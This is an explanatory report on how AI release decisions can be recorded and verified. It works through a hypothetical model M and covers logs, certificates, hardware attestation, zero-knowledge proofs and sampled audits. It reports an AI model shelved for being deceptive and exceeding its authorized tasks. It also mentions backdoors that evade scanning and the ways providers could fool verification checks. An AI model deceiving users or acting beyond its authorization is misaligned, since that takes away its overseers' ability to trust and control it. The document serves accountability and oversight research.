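Suppose the committee never voted on M, and in October a manager signs an approval dated 20 March. The developer can add it to the log, but only as the ninth entry. The assessor has a tree head from 27 March that covers eight entries, and the approval isn't among them. So the assessor can tell that the approval was added after the launch, whatever its date.

The log can't show when the manager signed. A committee that voted on 20 March but forgot to file the paperwork until October would leave the same trace. Birkholz and colleagues warn that the order of statements in a log may not match the order in which people issued them. A rule that requires a receipt before deployment removes the ambiguity, because M could not have gone live until the paperwork was filed.

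The log's own timestamps may also be unreliable, because a developer that runs the log controls its clock and could stamp the ninth entry with a date in March. Dated signatures from witnesses are better evidence. They show that the entry was added after the last signed tree head that doesn't cover it and no later than the first one that does. If witnesses sign once a day, their signatures can't show whether the committee approved M in the morning or in the evening. The developer can establish the order of two events by citing the earlier one in the record of the later one. For example, if the launch entry contains the digest of the committee's signed approval, the approval must have existed before the entry was written.

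### A log cut short

In April an engineer switches off M's filter and logs the change as a ninth entry. When the court asks for the log, the developer hands over a copy that ends at H, leaving out the new entry. The copy looks intact because its root matches the tree head the developer signed on 27 March. A later version of *Disclosure Evidence* makes the same point about receipts: a file with its end missing "still verifies internally", and detecting the cut requires a figure from outside the file.

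Suppose a developer gives a court a log with eight entries. If a witness has signed a tree head for nine, the court can ask where the ninth is. If nobody outside the developer ever saw nine entries, the court has no way to tell that one is missing.

Certificate Transparency requires the operator to sign a fresh tree head at least once in every merge delay, even when there is nothing new to log. A reader who asks for the current tree head and gets one from March therefore knows that something is wrong. The developer could still sign a fresh tree head for the shortened log, but a witness that had already signed a tree head covering nine entries would refuse to sign it.

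A log can be shortened for legitimate reasons. Under SCITT, a service that has lost control of its signing key can return the log to its state before the theft and issue new receipts from there. The operator should announce this, since to outsiders it looks the same as deleting the recent entries.

### A false entry, faithfully kept

If the engineer who logged test D had falsely written "passed" in March, the log would have preserved that false result. Birkholz and colleagues point out that registering a statement proves only that the issuer made it. Seyedkazemi Ardebili concedes that NovaFabric has the same limitation, since whoever holds the signing key can sign a false record that no later check will detect.

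The log does make a false entry harder to deny later. If a colleague produces the original test output showing a failure, the developer cannot claim to have reported that failure all along. The developer can register a correction, but the false entry stays in the log with its signature and its place in the sequence. This will discourage lying to the extent that people expect somebody to check, and that expectation depends on the assessor and the regulator rather than on the log.

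### Logging a confidential report

The assessor's report on M may describe how to get attack code out of the model, so the developer can't put the report in a public log. SCITT allows an issuer to sign a digest of a document instead of the document, so the log can contain the digest while the report stays private.

A plain digest of the report would let people test guesses about its contents, as it would with the assessor's pass mark. Beshane gives the same warning about fields with few possible values. A long report is harder to guess, but someone with a late draft that lacks only the final score could try every possible score. The assessor should therefore log a commitment to the report, made with a random number called a salt, and keep the salt private.

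Without reading the report, outsiders can use the signature on the entry to check who made the commitment, and the witnesses' signatures to check roughly when it entered the log. They can also check that the committee's approval cites this commitment. If a court later orders the developer to produce the report, the developer opens the commitment by handing over the report and the salt. If somebody has softened the report since March, it won't match the commitment.

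Until then, outsiders can't tell whether the report was favorable, or even whether there was one, because a commitment to any other file would look the same. If the developer and the assessor both lose the salt, or the exact version of the file, nobody can open the commitment. A regulator that intends to rely on such entries could ask for its own sealed copy of each report and salt at the time of logging.

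A dishonest developer could also log commitments to two reports, one favorable and one not, and later open whichever suited it. If the service's registration policy requires every statement about M to have the same value in SCITT's subject field, a reader can list them all and ask about the commitment that the developer hasn't opened.

A public log can reveal information that a company hasn't announced. Laurie and colleagues warn that people can learn about unannounced websites from the names in certificate logs, and Birkholz and colleagues note that a log can reveal the order in which a company built, signed and uploaded its products. Even if M's log contains only commitments, a competitor could see a burst of entries in early March and guess that a launch was near. The developer can avoid this by keeping the log private and publishing only the witnessed tree heads. The public can then no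 longer monitor the entries, but the developer can still give a regulator or a court an inclusion proof for any entry they ask about.

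## What should the record of a release decision contain?

A log preserves whatever the developer enters, so the developer needs to know what to enter. Ojewale and colleagues propose a list that runs from a model's training data to its last incident report:

- Training: the sources and licences of the data, the filtering steps, the training settings, and the test results that the developer used to justify release.
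- Choice of a base model, for a company that builds on somebody else's: its name and version, where the company got it, any licence limits, the uses that the company intends or rules out, and the person who answers for the project.
- Adaptation and testing: the versions of the dataset and code, the settings, what the tests covered, and the limitations that people knew about when they signed off.
- Deployment: which version went live, where and when, with which prompts, tools and filters, and who has the power to change it or roll it back.
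- Operation: how much people used the system, the results of repeated checks, and, for each incident, who dealt with it, what evidence they consulted and what they decided.

Software can write most of these entries, but people have to write the ones about decisions, which the design divides into three kinds. An approval authorises something, such as a launch. A waiver permits a departure from a normal rule, for a limited time or purpose. An attestation states that something is true, such as that testing was complete. Each names the person responsible and gives the reason, any limits, and references to supporting documents.

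Entries of both sorts carry the identifiers of the model, dataset or deployment they concern, so an investigator can find every entry about M and read them in order. Suppose M's filter wasn't ready on 27 March and a manager allowed the service to run without it for a week. The technical entries would show a launch with no filter, and the waiver would show that this was deliberate, who allowed it, why, and when the permission ran out. An industry could also add stricter rules to the common format, such as a ban on deployment entries without an earlier approval that covers them.

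Ojewale and colleagues have published a small Python library that implements part of this. Once a developer adds a few lines to a training script, the library logs the start of training, each evaluation and each saved checkpoint. Another component logs digests of users' requests and the model's responses. A command-line tool prompts the approver for a name, a reason and a scope. The library stores all the entries in one text file as a hash chain, and a checking program reports the first entry that breaks the chain.

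The chain has no signatures, and an insider can rewrite it unless somebody outside holds a recent digest. It also doesn't prove that the named approver typed the approval. The paper suggests adding signatures and outside timestamping for more serious use.

The paper reports no test of the library in an organization. Its two cases, the bank's mortgage assistant and a hospital system that drafts doctors' notes, are illustrations. Ojewale and colleagues leave to future research how auditors would use such a trail and whether it would change anyone's behavior.

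### From evidence to a verdict

An audit trail records how people reached a decision. Two proposals from 2026 would have software reach a verdict from the evidence.

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* describes a "promotion gate" that checks models before they enter a company's training and production servers. The gate checks the file format, verifies any signatures and build records, and scans the package for malicious code. It then allows, quarantines or blocks the model and logs the reasons. In the paper's example, a team downloads an unsigned checkpoint in a format that can run code while loading. The gate quarantines the checkpoint and lists what is missing. A company with a sandbox can also load the model there, and the gate blocks the model if it tries to contact an outside server.

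The gate relies on the company's servers to enforce its verdicts and keep logs. It doesn't require every model to arrive with a trustworthy signature, which is realistic because few do. The paper acknowledges that static scanning can't fully detect subtle backdoors, which are harmful behaviors that appear only on a rare trigger. The four-page position paper includes an evaluation plan but reports no results or users.

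*AI Deployment Authorisation* describes a scheme for deciding whether a system may operate in a particular country for a particular purpose. The scheme first checks that all required evidence is present, then scores the deployment from 0 to 100 on five dimensions: risk, alignment with human goals and rules, effects on third parties, human control, and auditability. In high-risk settings, every score must reach a threshold that the policy sets for that country and purpose, so good test results can't make up for a missing off switch. The outcome is approval, approval with conditions, or denial.

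The scheme records the basis for each outcome in an Audit Package, which contains the policy version, a description of the deployment, a list of the evidence, the test results, the five scores, the decision, and digests of all these items. The certificate is short and gives the scope, the conditions, an expiry date, and the digest of the package.

The paper defines risk as the probability and severity of harm, yet its rule approves a deployment only if the risk score is high enough. Presumably a high score means low risk, but the definition doesn't make this clear. The paper also says that a digest mismatch would expose a fake audit, but it would expose only an audit that someone altered after filing it.

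The scheme depends on regulators setting thresholds and on insurers refusing to cover systems without a certificate. In the paper's timeline, insurers start in 2026–2027 and regulators follow from 2027, but the paper names no insurer or regulator that has agreed to take part.

Neither proposal would have settled the question M's committee faced. M would probably pass the promotion gate, because its developer can sign the files and they contain no malware. The authorisation scheme does cover whether M is too dangerous to deploy, but the result depends on how someone converts the assessor's report into a number between 0 and 100, and the paper gives no formula for that.

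### When an old test result still counts

Suppose an engineer edits one of M's filters on 26 March, the day before launch. Repeating every test could take weeks, while repeating none might leave the committee relying on results for a system that no longer exists. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026), in *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, set out six conditions under which an old result can stand in for a new one:

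1. Somebody whom the release policy authorises for that test signed the result.
2. The policy's rules for the test (its inputs, the maximum age of a result and the authorised signers) are still the same.
3. The intended use, the setting and the level of risk are the same.
4. Every input that the policy lists for the test has the same digest as before.
5. The result hasn't expired.
6. The result was a pass.

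M's lower-precision weights would fail the fourth condition because their digest differs from checkpoint 40's. The developer would have to repeat the assessor's tests on the new weights or have somebody sign a waiver.

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla built a release gate that checks all six conditions. It takes the list of required tests from the policy, not from the software that schedules tests, so a scheduling mistake can delay a release but can't let an untested model through. They tested the gate against nine manipulations and faults, such as changing a failure to a pass after signing, reusing results from a different deployment, and having the model's own team sign its results. The gate stopped eight. A gate that mainly checked for signed passes stopped three, and a gate that released a model whenever all the scheduled tests had passed stopped one.

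All three gates missed the same case. A fairness test depended on a definition of population groups that wasn't on the test's list of inputs. When somebody changed the definition, every listed digest still matched, so the old result looked valid.

To see how common such gaps are, Mukhopadhyay and Nalla replayed the history of 714 public projects that use Data Version Control (DVC). DVC divides a machine-learning project into stages, such as preparing data, training and evaluation, and reruns a stage only if its definition or one of its listed inputs has changed. The researchers went through 38,083 commits (saved sets of changes) and worked out which stages DVC would have rerun after each. They also traced which code and configuration files each stage refers to. If one of those files had changed and DVC would still have reused the old result, they counted the result as stale. They compared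 DVC's rule with three stricter ones:

| What triggers a rerun | Stages rerun | Commits with a stale result | Commits with a stale result, counting changes to installed software |
|---|---|---|---|
| A change to a listed input (DVC's rule) | 16.6% | 3.3% | 13.2% |
| The same, or a change to imported code | 18.4% | 0.4% | 10.5% |
| The same, or a change to installed software | 26.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
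| A change to a listed input; everything reruns if a changed file is on no list | 54.7% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

DVC's rule therefore avoided 83.4% of the work, but 31% of the projects had a stale result at least once. Stale results were most common in evaluation stages, where they made up 4.9% of the results that DVC would have reused, compared with 2.8% in training and 2.0% in data preparation. This is a problem for release records because evaluation results are the evidence that a committee reads.

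A stale result may still be correct. The researchers examined 40 cases by hand and found a real unlisted input in 36, but the change plausibly affected the result in only 14. That works out at about 1.2% of all commits. They also tried to rerun 40 flagged stages, but could properly compare only three, and the output had changed in one of those. Most of the others failed because of missing files, software that was missing or wouldn't install, or other errors in the code. The study therefore gives much stronger evidence of how often the lists are incomplete than of how often this produces a wrong number.

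One of the projects belongs to the Cook County Assessor's Office in Illinois, which publishes the software behind its home valuations. In January 2024, a one-line change to the evaluation script affected the statistics on how evenly the model values properties. The script wasn't on the stage's list of inputs, so DVC would have kept the old statistics. The researchers found stale results in 83 of the 264 commits before August 2024, when the maintainers added the scripts to the lists, and in none of the 141 commits afterwards.

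Many public DVC projects are coursework or personal experiments, and most commits aren't releases, so these rates may not apply to a frontier developer. Automatically tracing imported code eliminated 87% of the commits with stale results and raised the share of stages rerun by less than two percentage points.

Rerunning a random sample of reused tests helps less. If a developer reruns a fraction ρ of them at each release, the chance that a given gap goes unnoticed through n releases is (1 − ρ)ⁿ, assuming that the gap affects every release and that a rerun always reveals it. With ρ at 10% and ten releases, the chance is about 35%.

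The six conditions also assume that the same inputs produce the same verdict. A language model may answer the same question differently each time, so the policy has to specify a statistical rule, such as how many attempts M gets at each task and what share it may solve.

### A certificate for M

M's certificate might contain the following. All the details are invented.

| Field | Entry for M |
|---|---|
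| Decision | Release, provided that a filter blocks requests for attack code. The committee voted on 20 March; engineers installed the filter on 25 March. |
| Model tested | Digest of the manifest for checkpoint 40 |
| System released | Digests of the lower-precision weights, system prompt, both filters, tool list and routing rules |
| Policy | Digest of the release policy in force on 20 March |
| Tests | For each test: name and version, who ran it, what they ran it on, the tools and number of attempts they allowed, the score, and the digest of the full output |
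| Threshold | M may solve at most 5% of the attack tasks. The developer fixed this figure on 1 March. |
| Known failures | In the repeat test (entry D in the log), M solved 8% of the tasks without filters. |
| Waivers | Nobody has repeated the assessor's tests on the lower-precision weights. The head of safety accepts this until 30 April. |
| Evidence read | Digests of the developer's own results and of the summary of the assessor's report |
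| Approvers | Names and roles of the five committee members, each of whom signed the record of the vote: four for, one against |
| Dissent | The member who voted against wanted to see test D repeated with the filter on. |
| Scope | Hosted service only. The developer may not publish the weights or connect M to tools that run code. |
| Expiry | 27 September, or earlier if anybody changes the released system |

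The developer couldn't have signed this on 20 March, because the filter didn't exist yet and so had no digest. The committee's vote and the certificate are therefore separate documents. The developer signs the certificate, which cites the vote, just before launch.

The certificate lists the tested model and the released system separately, so a reader can see that they differ. The waiver records that a named person has accepted the risk until a fixed date. Without it, the difference would look like an oversight.

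The record should include the settings of each test, because a low score may only mean that the testers didn't try very hard. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a one-off test of a model's capabilities as a lower bound on what the model can do, since it may do more with better techniques and tools. The hospital's lawyers will want to know if the assessor gave M only one attempt per task when the intruder made fifty.

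The "evidence read" field shows that the committee had only a summary of the assessor's report. If the summary left out a warning that was in the full report, the court has to determine who wrote the summary.

None of the three proposals for what to record or how to decide includes a field for dissent. A record of dissent would be useful to a court, which could start with the objection and ask what the committee did about it. But members who expect a court to read their objections may prefer to raise them off the record. The developer could reduce this problem by keeping the reasons for dissent confidential and logging only a cryptographic commitment to them, though a court could still order the developer to reveal them.

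### Decisions not to release

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorized to perform. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope or on telling users what it had done.

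Outsiders know little more than that. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. The press accounts describe the problems in general terms, without giving scores or a threshold or saying who made the decision.

One reason to record a decision not to release a model in the same place as approvals is that the model may have descendants. Thezvi's newsletter post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the *Journal* as saying that OpenAI hopes to train future models from the same base model. Reviewers of those models should be able to see what GPT-6.1 Astra failed and what OpenAI changed afterwards. If the record contains only approvals, the descendants will appear to have a clean history.

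A record of refusals also helps readers judge how much to trust a pass. Suppose a test wrongly passes an unsafe model 5% of the time. If the errors are independent, a developer that tests twenty unsafe checkpoints has a 64% chance of getting at least one pass. The certificate for that checkpoint would accurately report that it passed, but a reader who knew about the other nineteen would trust it much less.

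Both schemes for reaching a verdict would keep some record of refusals. The promotion gate logs every model it quarantines or blocks. Under the scheme in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, a denied system would also get an Audit Package, but only approved systems would get certificates, so anyone who looked only at certificates would miss the denials.

Developers have understandable reasons not to publish refusals to release a model, which can reveal unannounced products and embarrassing weaknesses. They could instead log a cryptographic commitment to each refusal and reveal its contents to a regulator that reviews the next model. OpenAI deserves some credit for announcing this refusal. Thezvi reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, classed it as "normal course". If it is normal for OpenAI to reject a candidate, the company has probably rejected others without telling the public.

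### What developers publish about approval

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires sufficient safeguards before deployment for any system that could amplify existing routes to severe harm. The *Frontier Governance Framework* commits OpenAI to documenting why it considers a model's risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that reasoning. Recommendations from the company's Safety Advisory Group inform this justification. OpenAI then records the results of its risk assessment in a Model Report and publishes details in a system card, which accompanies the model's launch.

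It is less clear who approves a particular release. OpenAI's November post *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says a model needs one safety review to move from research to use by employees and another before public release. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review the company's determinations, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Readers can't tell from this wording whether either body looked at any given model.

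The post also says that OpenAI has introduced safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines these as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used them long before AI developers did. In September, OpenAI set out how it would make a safety case for training a new model. Thezvi thought this would be a great improvement if OpenAI fully implemented it, but wasn't sure it would be enough. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that in November OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside assessors whose work is meant to complement the safety cases.

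In a safety case for training, the developer has to argue that it can contain a model that is still changing, perhaps months before anybody knows what the final checkpoint can do. M's committee decided whether to release the finished system to the public, and that decision needs a separate argument. The release certificate should still cite the training safety case by its digest.

Other developers' policies have also been vague about accountability. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation non-profit METR, found that all three policies it discusses express an intention to explore oversight by boards or third parties. Such an intention doesn't specify who signs off on a release.

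None of the OpenAI documents describes a signed release decision or a log of decisions that outsiders can check. The nearest thing is a public changelog, which OpenAI promises to update within 30 days of a material change to the *Frontier Governance Framework*. But the changelog records changes to the rules, not decisions made under them. The framework also lists detailed logging and approval by several people among its security controls on access to unreleased weights, but the public can't inspect those logs.

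OpenAI could make its release decisions checkable without publishing anything confidential. It already writes a justification for accepting each model's risks, so on launch day it could put a cryptographic commitment to that document in a witnessed log.

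## Can an outsider check that the model being served is the one that was tested?

The hospital reaches M over the internet. The developer's server labels each response with a model name, and the hospital has no weight files to hash. Even if the developer has published the digest of checkpoint 40 and logged every approval, the hospital has to trust the developer's claim that checkpoint 40 produced the response.

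Abraham and Bucknall measured how much providers do to help customers in this position. Their August 2026 scorecard covers nine companies that sell access to their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. It also covers seven hosts, such as AWS Bedrock and Replicate, that run models from several developers.

One rater scored each company on up to 29 questions, using only public documents, terms of service and ordinary access to its API (the interface customers' software uses to send requests to a model). A co-author later checked whether the evidence supported the scores. When no company met a criterion, the researchers searched for counterexamples before recording a zero. A zero therefore means they found no public evidence, though a company may do more in private.

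| What the provider does | Providers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Gives its models versioned or dated identifiers | 9 |
| Publishes quantitative safety metrics | 7 |
| Documents an identifier that customers can pin to one fixed version | 5 |
| Publishes which version each general name currently points to | 2 |
| Names the exact version that it tested | 1, in part |
| Lets outsiders match an API response to the evaluation of the model behind it | 0 |

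Most of these companies publish serious safety tests, but a customer can't link those tests to the model version behind a particular response. Anthropic gets the partial pass because its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 names a fixed version, though some of the card's figures come from other versions. Chatbot users know even less than API customers, because none of the seven companies that run both a chatbot and an API discloses which dated version the chatbot uses.

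### GPT-5 and Replicate

The chain of custody can break even for a well-documented model such as GPT-5 from OpenAI, which had the highest total on the scorecard (23 out of 37 points). The 40-page system card gives safety scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", which are names for product lines. An API customer can request a dated version, such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", but the card doesn't state which dated version OpenAI tested, so the customer can't tell whether the scores apply to the model that answered. OpenAI's usage policies also cover the whole service rather than a particular version, so an auditor can't tell which revision of the rules applied to the tested system.

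Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that an outsider could repeat an evaluation through the API to see if the live model performs about as well as before. A large difference would be a warning that the model may not be the one that was tested, but a similar score would not prove that it is, because two different models can get similar scores.

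The provider's terms may also forbid such a check. According to Abraham and Bucknall, six of the nine companies restrict benchmarking, either explicitly or through broader clauses about competing products. Cohere, which came second on the scorecard, prohibits benchmarking outright. In July 2025 Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause about competing products, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns.

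Replicate comes closest to solving the problem. It identifies each version of a model by a digest of its contents and lets customers keep using old versions. If the assessor had tested a model there and recorded the digest, the hospital could request that version months later. Abraham and Bucknall conclude that this lets an evaluator verify that the tested and served models are bit-for-bit identical. I think this slightly overstates what the evaluator can verify, because a customer without the files still relies on Replicate to run the version that the digest identifies. But the digest rules out a routine update under an unchanged name, and it gives the customer a precise claim to hold Replicate to.

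### Testing and serving inside protected hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) encrypts its memory and blocks access even by the host computer's administrators. To produce the hardware attestation, a secure chip measures the firmware and software that the TEE loads at startup, then signs the measurements with a key that is meant never to leave the chip.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use TEEs to connect a model's test to its later use. For M, their scheme would work like this:

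1. The assessor and the regulator agree on the test code and data.
2. A TEE starts up from published software and creates a key pair. Its attestation covers both the software and the public key, and the developer and the assessor each check it.
3. The developer encrypts M's weights so that only this TEE can read them. The assessor does the same with the test code and data, so neither party sees the other's files.
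4. The TEE decrypts everything, computes the digests and runs the tests. A sandbox stops the test code and the model from interfering with the rest of the TEE's software.
5. The TEE issues an attestation that ties the digests of the weights, code and data to one overall result, and publishes it in a transparency log.
6. When the service opens, a TEE fetches that attestation and loads the developer's weights. If their digest doesn't match, it refuses to run.
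7. The hospital checks the serving TEE's attestation and sends an encrypted prompt. The response comes with a further attestation that links the model, the test result, the prompt and the response.

If M then gave the hospital a dangerous answer, the hospital could show the regulator that a model with a passing score had produced it.

The scheme also has an optional step in which a TEE lowers a model's precision and attests to the digests of both versions. Outsiders would then know that M's lower-precision weights came from checkpoint 40 without having to rebuild them, which Liu and Tsai found difficult. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a developer could use this step to convince people that a test of the lower-precision version is a valid approximation of the full one. But the attestation shows only where the lower-precision version came from, and the two versions may behave differently.

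The researchers built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. It ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on an ordinary processor, because this type of TEE couldn't use a GPU, the kind of chip that normally runs language models. Memory was also short, so they stored the weights at 4-bit precision. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks and compared the enclave with the same processor without an enclave and with a GPU running the model at 16-bit precision:

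| | Enclave | Processor without enclave | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on a general-knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

A 500-token answer would take about four and a half minutes in the enclave. The paper's introduction gives a cost of 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but that figure is for the processor without an enclave. Based on the prices in the table, inference in the enclave cost about 48 times as much as on the GPU.

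TEEs that include a GPU should add much less overhead. Schnabl and colleagues expect it to be as low as five times, while *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) cites about 20% for NVIDIA's H100 chip. Model size is another obstacle, because large models need many GPUs and Scher and Thiergart noted in late 2024 that the H100's protected mode worked on only one.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way around the memory limit. The provider runs the model on its usual hardware, records the values that pass from one block of layers to the next, and sends the customer digests of those values. The customer later picks a block to check. A TEE recomputes only that block and compares the results, allowing for small rounding differences. The same method works for fine-tuning. If the hospital had paid a cloud provider to fine-tune a model, it could use these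 checks as evidence that the result came from the named parent. With only a signed lineage record, it would have to take that claim on trust.

One limit of *Attestable Audits* that faster chips won't remove is that the parties must agree on the test code in advance. M's assessor, by contrast, spent two weeks probing the model and may have changed course after seeing early results. Scher and Thiergart point out that a good evaluation may involve fine-tuning the model or studying its internals, and that specifying in advance what an evaluator may do inside a TEE would be complicated.

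An attestation is also limited to what the TEE measures, which in the paper is the model's weights and code. For M, the TEE would have to measure the system prompt and filters too.

### When the owner of the machine is the suspect

A hospital that relies on hardware attestation has to trust the chip instead of the developer's word. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) says this means trusting the manufacturer's root keys, its firmware, and the chip's resistance to side channels, which are clues such as timing or power use that can reveal a secret. Anyone who extracts a chip's signing key can sign a report about software that never ran, and the report would pass the hospital's check.

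Cloud customers use TEEs mainly to keep their data safe from the cloud company and from other tenants. M's case is harder because the developer is the party under suspicion and may own the servers. A developer that owns them can open them, attach equipment to the memory and take as long as it likes. Schnabl and colleagues mention several known kinds of attack on TEEs, including memory aliasing, which makes two addresses lead to the same physical memory so that software outside the TEE can reach data inside it.

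Schnabl and colleagues nevertheless rely on isolation and memory encryption to keep out attackers with physical access. But Scher and Thiergart, citing a 2023 NVIDIA white paper, report that the company did not design its protected mode to withstand advanced physical attacks. That is reasonable for a customer who trusts the data center's physical security, but it gives little assurance to a hospital that doubts the data center's operators. Scher and Thiergart also think that AI chips haven't had enough real-world testing for anyone to be confident in their security. Jin and colleagues leave attacks on TEEs out of their analysis.

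A flaw in a TEE's firmware is easier to deal with than a probe on the machine's memory. If researchers find a firmware flaw, verifiers can reject attestations from the affected version, because each attestation identifies the firmware the chip loaded. But an attestation from a probed machine may look normal.

The developer could rent servers from an independent cloud company, so its own staff can't touch them. The hospital then has to trust that company not to help the developer. In the prototype, Amazon both supplied the enclave technology and owned the machines. Cameras and tamper-evident seals would also help if an inspector checks them.

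Another option is to repeat the test on TEEs from several manufacturers. Each reader can then rely on the manufacturer it trusts, and an attacker would have to break every type of chip to fool every reader. Schnabl and colleagues warn that this increases the risk of a leak, because breaking any one of the TEEs is enough to expose M's weights or the assessor's test data.

### Proving a response mathematically

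A zero-knowledge proof could show, without relying on a chip's secret key, that M produced a response. The developer commits to M's weights once. With each response, it supplies a proof that the committed weights give this output for this prompt. The proof does not reveal the weights.

Most of the work in a language model is multiplying large tables of numbers, and there is a quick way to check a multiplication. Suppose the developer claims that table A times table B equals table C. The verifier picks a random column of numbers, r, and tests whether

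A × (B × r) = C × r.

Multiplying a table by a single column is much faster than multiplying two tables, and if C is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ. The developer must commit to C before it learns r, because otherwise it could choose a wrong C that passes. Proof systems use similar random checks, but run them on committed values, so the verifier never sees A or B.

*NanoZK* (2026) builds the proof layer by layer:

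1. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights.
2. It runs the model and publishes a digest of the values that leave each layer.
3. It proves for each layer that the output follows from the input and the committed weights. Separate machines can work on different layers at the same time.
4. The verifier checks that the commitment belongs to the announced model, then checks every proof. One failure is enough to reject the response.

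Checking is cheap, but proving is slow. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) timed proofs for GPT-2, a family of small models from 2019. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed an existing system called zkLLM on a model with 7 billion parameters, or weights. Jin and colleagues quote a figure for a larger model, and Song measured a system that checks only a random sample of the calculations:

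| Model | Time to make a proof | What the time covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 104 seconds | 16 tokens of context | *Bits Under ZK-LLM* |
| GPT-2 Large | 526 seconds | 16 tokens of context | *Bits Under ZK-LLM* |
| Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds | One run of the model | *Towards Verifiable AI* |
| A 13-billion-parameter model | Up to 15 minutes | One token of output | Jin and colleagues |
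| Qwen3-0.6B | 450 seconds | A sample of the calculations | Song |

The systems use different hardware and methods, so the rows can't be used to rank them. Verifying the Llama-2 proof took 2.4 seconds, and verifying Song's took about 10 milliseconds. Song also cites FlashProve, the most efficient earlier system Song knows of. FlashProve's proving time per GPU is 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary eight-GPU server takes to process the prompt.

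Committing to the weights also takes time, but the developer does it only once per model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a paper about proving how a model was trained, reports that this took 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters on models of up to 13 billion. At the same rate, a trillion-parameter model would take about a day and a half, though the study didn't test models that large. A developer can wait that long before a release, but spending several minutes on a proof for every answer is impractical.

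*Towards Verifiable AI* offers a much faster method. The developer commits to a record of the computation in under 6 milliseconds, then reveals the values along one path through the network, which the customer checks in about 12 milliseconds. But if the customer doesn't have the model, the proof must include the weights on that path, so a developer with secret weights would reveal a small part of the model with every proof.

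Language models run on floating-point arithmetic, which rounds constantly, while the earlier proof systems use whole numbers. According to Song, these systems therefore prove the behavior of an integer copy of the model. The copy and the real model can diverge in a long answer, or when two words are almost equally likely, and then even an honest provider can't produce a valid proof.

Song's system works with the model as served. After each response, it checks a random sample of calculations and accepts results that are within the expected rounding error. The published commitment also covers the hidden system prompt and the rule for choosing words, so it describes more of the deployed system than a digest of the weights does. It doesn't cover separate filter models, so M's filters would need their own commitment.

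Although the check is called a proof, a provider using the default settings could skip just under half of the computation and still pass every time. Song argues that realistic cheating wouldn't stay below that limit, because a provider that sends a request to a cheaper model gets nearly all of the computation wrong.

A tighter limit would require many more checks. The software picks the sample by hashing the provider's own record, so a cheating provider can alter the record slightly and try again until it gets a sample that misses the errors. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts. If half of the computation is wrong, 105 random checks all miss it with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵, and 2⁶⁴ attempts raise the provider's chance of success to at most 2⁻⁴¹. The system makes 105 checks in each of three categories, or 315 in all. To catch a provider equally reliably when only a tenth of the computation is wrong, it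 would need 2,073 checks in all, and each proof would take about 6.6 times as much work.

Song is an independent researcher and published this work as a preprint. According to the paper, the argument that the fastest version of the system reveals nothing about the weights is unfinished.

### Checking a random sample of responses

Proving that every response came from the tested model takes too much computation, but a customer can check a few at random to learn whether substitution is common. Suppose M's developer sends 1% of requests to a cheaper model, and a check always detects a substituted response. One random check has a 99% chance of missing the substitution. The chance that 300 checks all miss it is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, so the customer has about a 95% chance of finding at least one case.

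This holds whether the service answers ten thousand requests a day or ten billion. But it depends heavily on how common the substitution is and how reliable the check is. If α is the share of substituted responses and d is the chance that a check recognizes one, then n checks find at least one with probability 1 − (1 − αd)ⁿ:

| Share of responses substituted | Chance that a check recognizes one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
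|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | About 300 |
| 0.1% | 100% | About 3,000 |
| 10% | 1.3% | About 2,300 |
| 1% | 1.3% | About 23,000 |

Guo and colleagues designed IMMACULATE around this sum. The provider first publishes a commitment to a full-precision reference model. It then serves customers as usual, but records the scores the model gives to possible next tokens and returns a commitment to those scores with each response. An auditor sends requests that look like any customer's, then identifies itself after receiving a response and demands a proof.

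To make the proof, the provider reruns the request on the reference model and forces it to choose the same tokens as the original response. Without this step, a tiny rounding difference could change one word and make the rest of the two answers diverge. The proof gives the difference between the recorded and reference scores at each token. Rounding causes small differences even when the service is honest, but using a cheaper model causes many large ones. With Llama 3 70B, 0.017% of tokens differed by more than the researchers' threshold when the service was honest. The share rose to 1.7% when they lowered the precision from 16 bits to 8, and to 11% when they substituted the 8-billion-parameter version.

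From a single response, the method detected a substituted model 42% to 99% of the time, depending on the models and the type of question. It detected reduced precision only 1.3% to 10.3% of the time. M's developer lowered the precision before launch, which affected every response. If the developer had claimed to serve the original weights, an auditor would have needed to check about 30 to 230 responses for a 95% chance of detecting the change.

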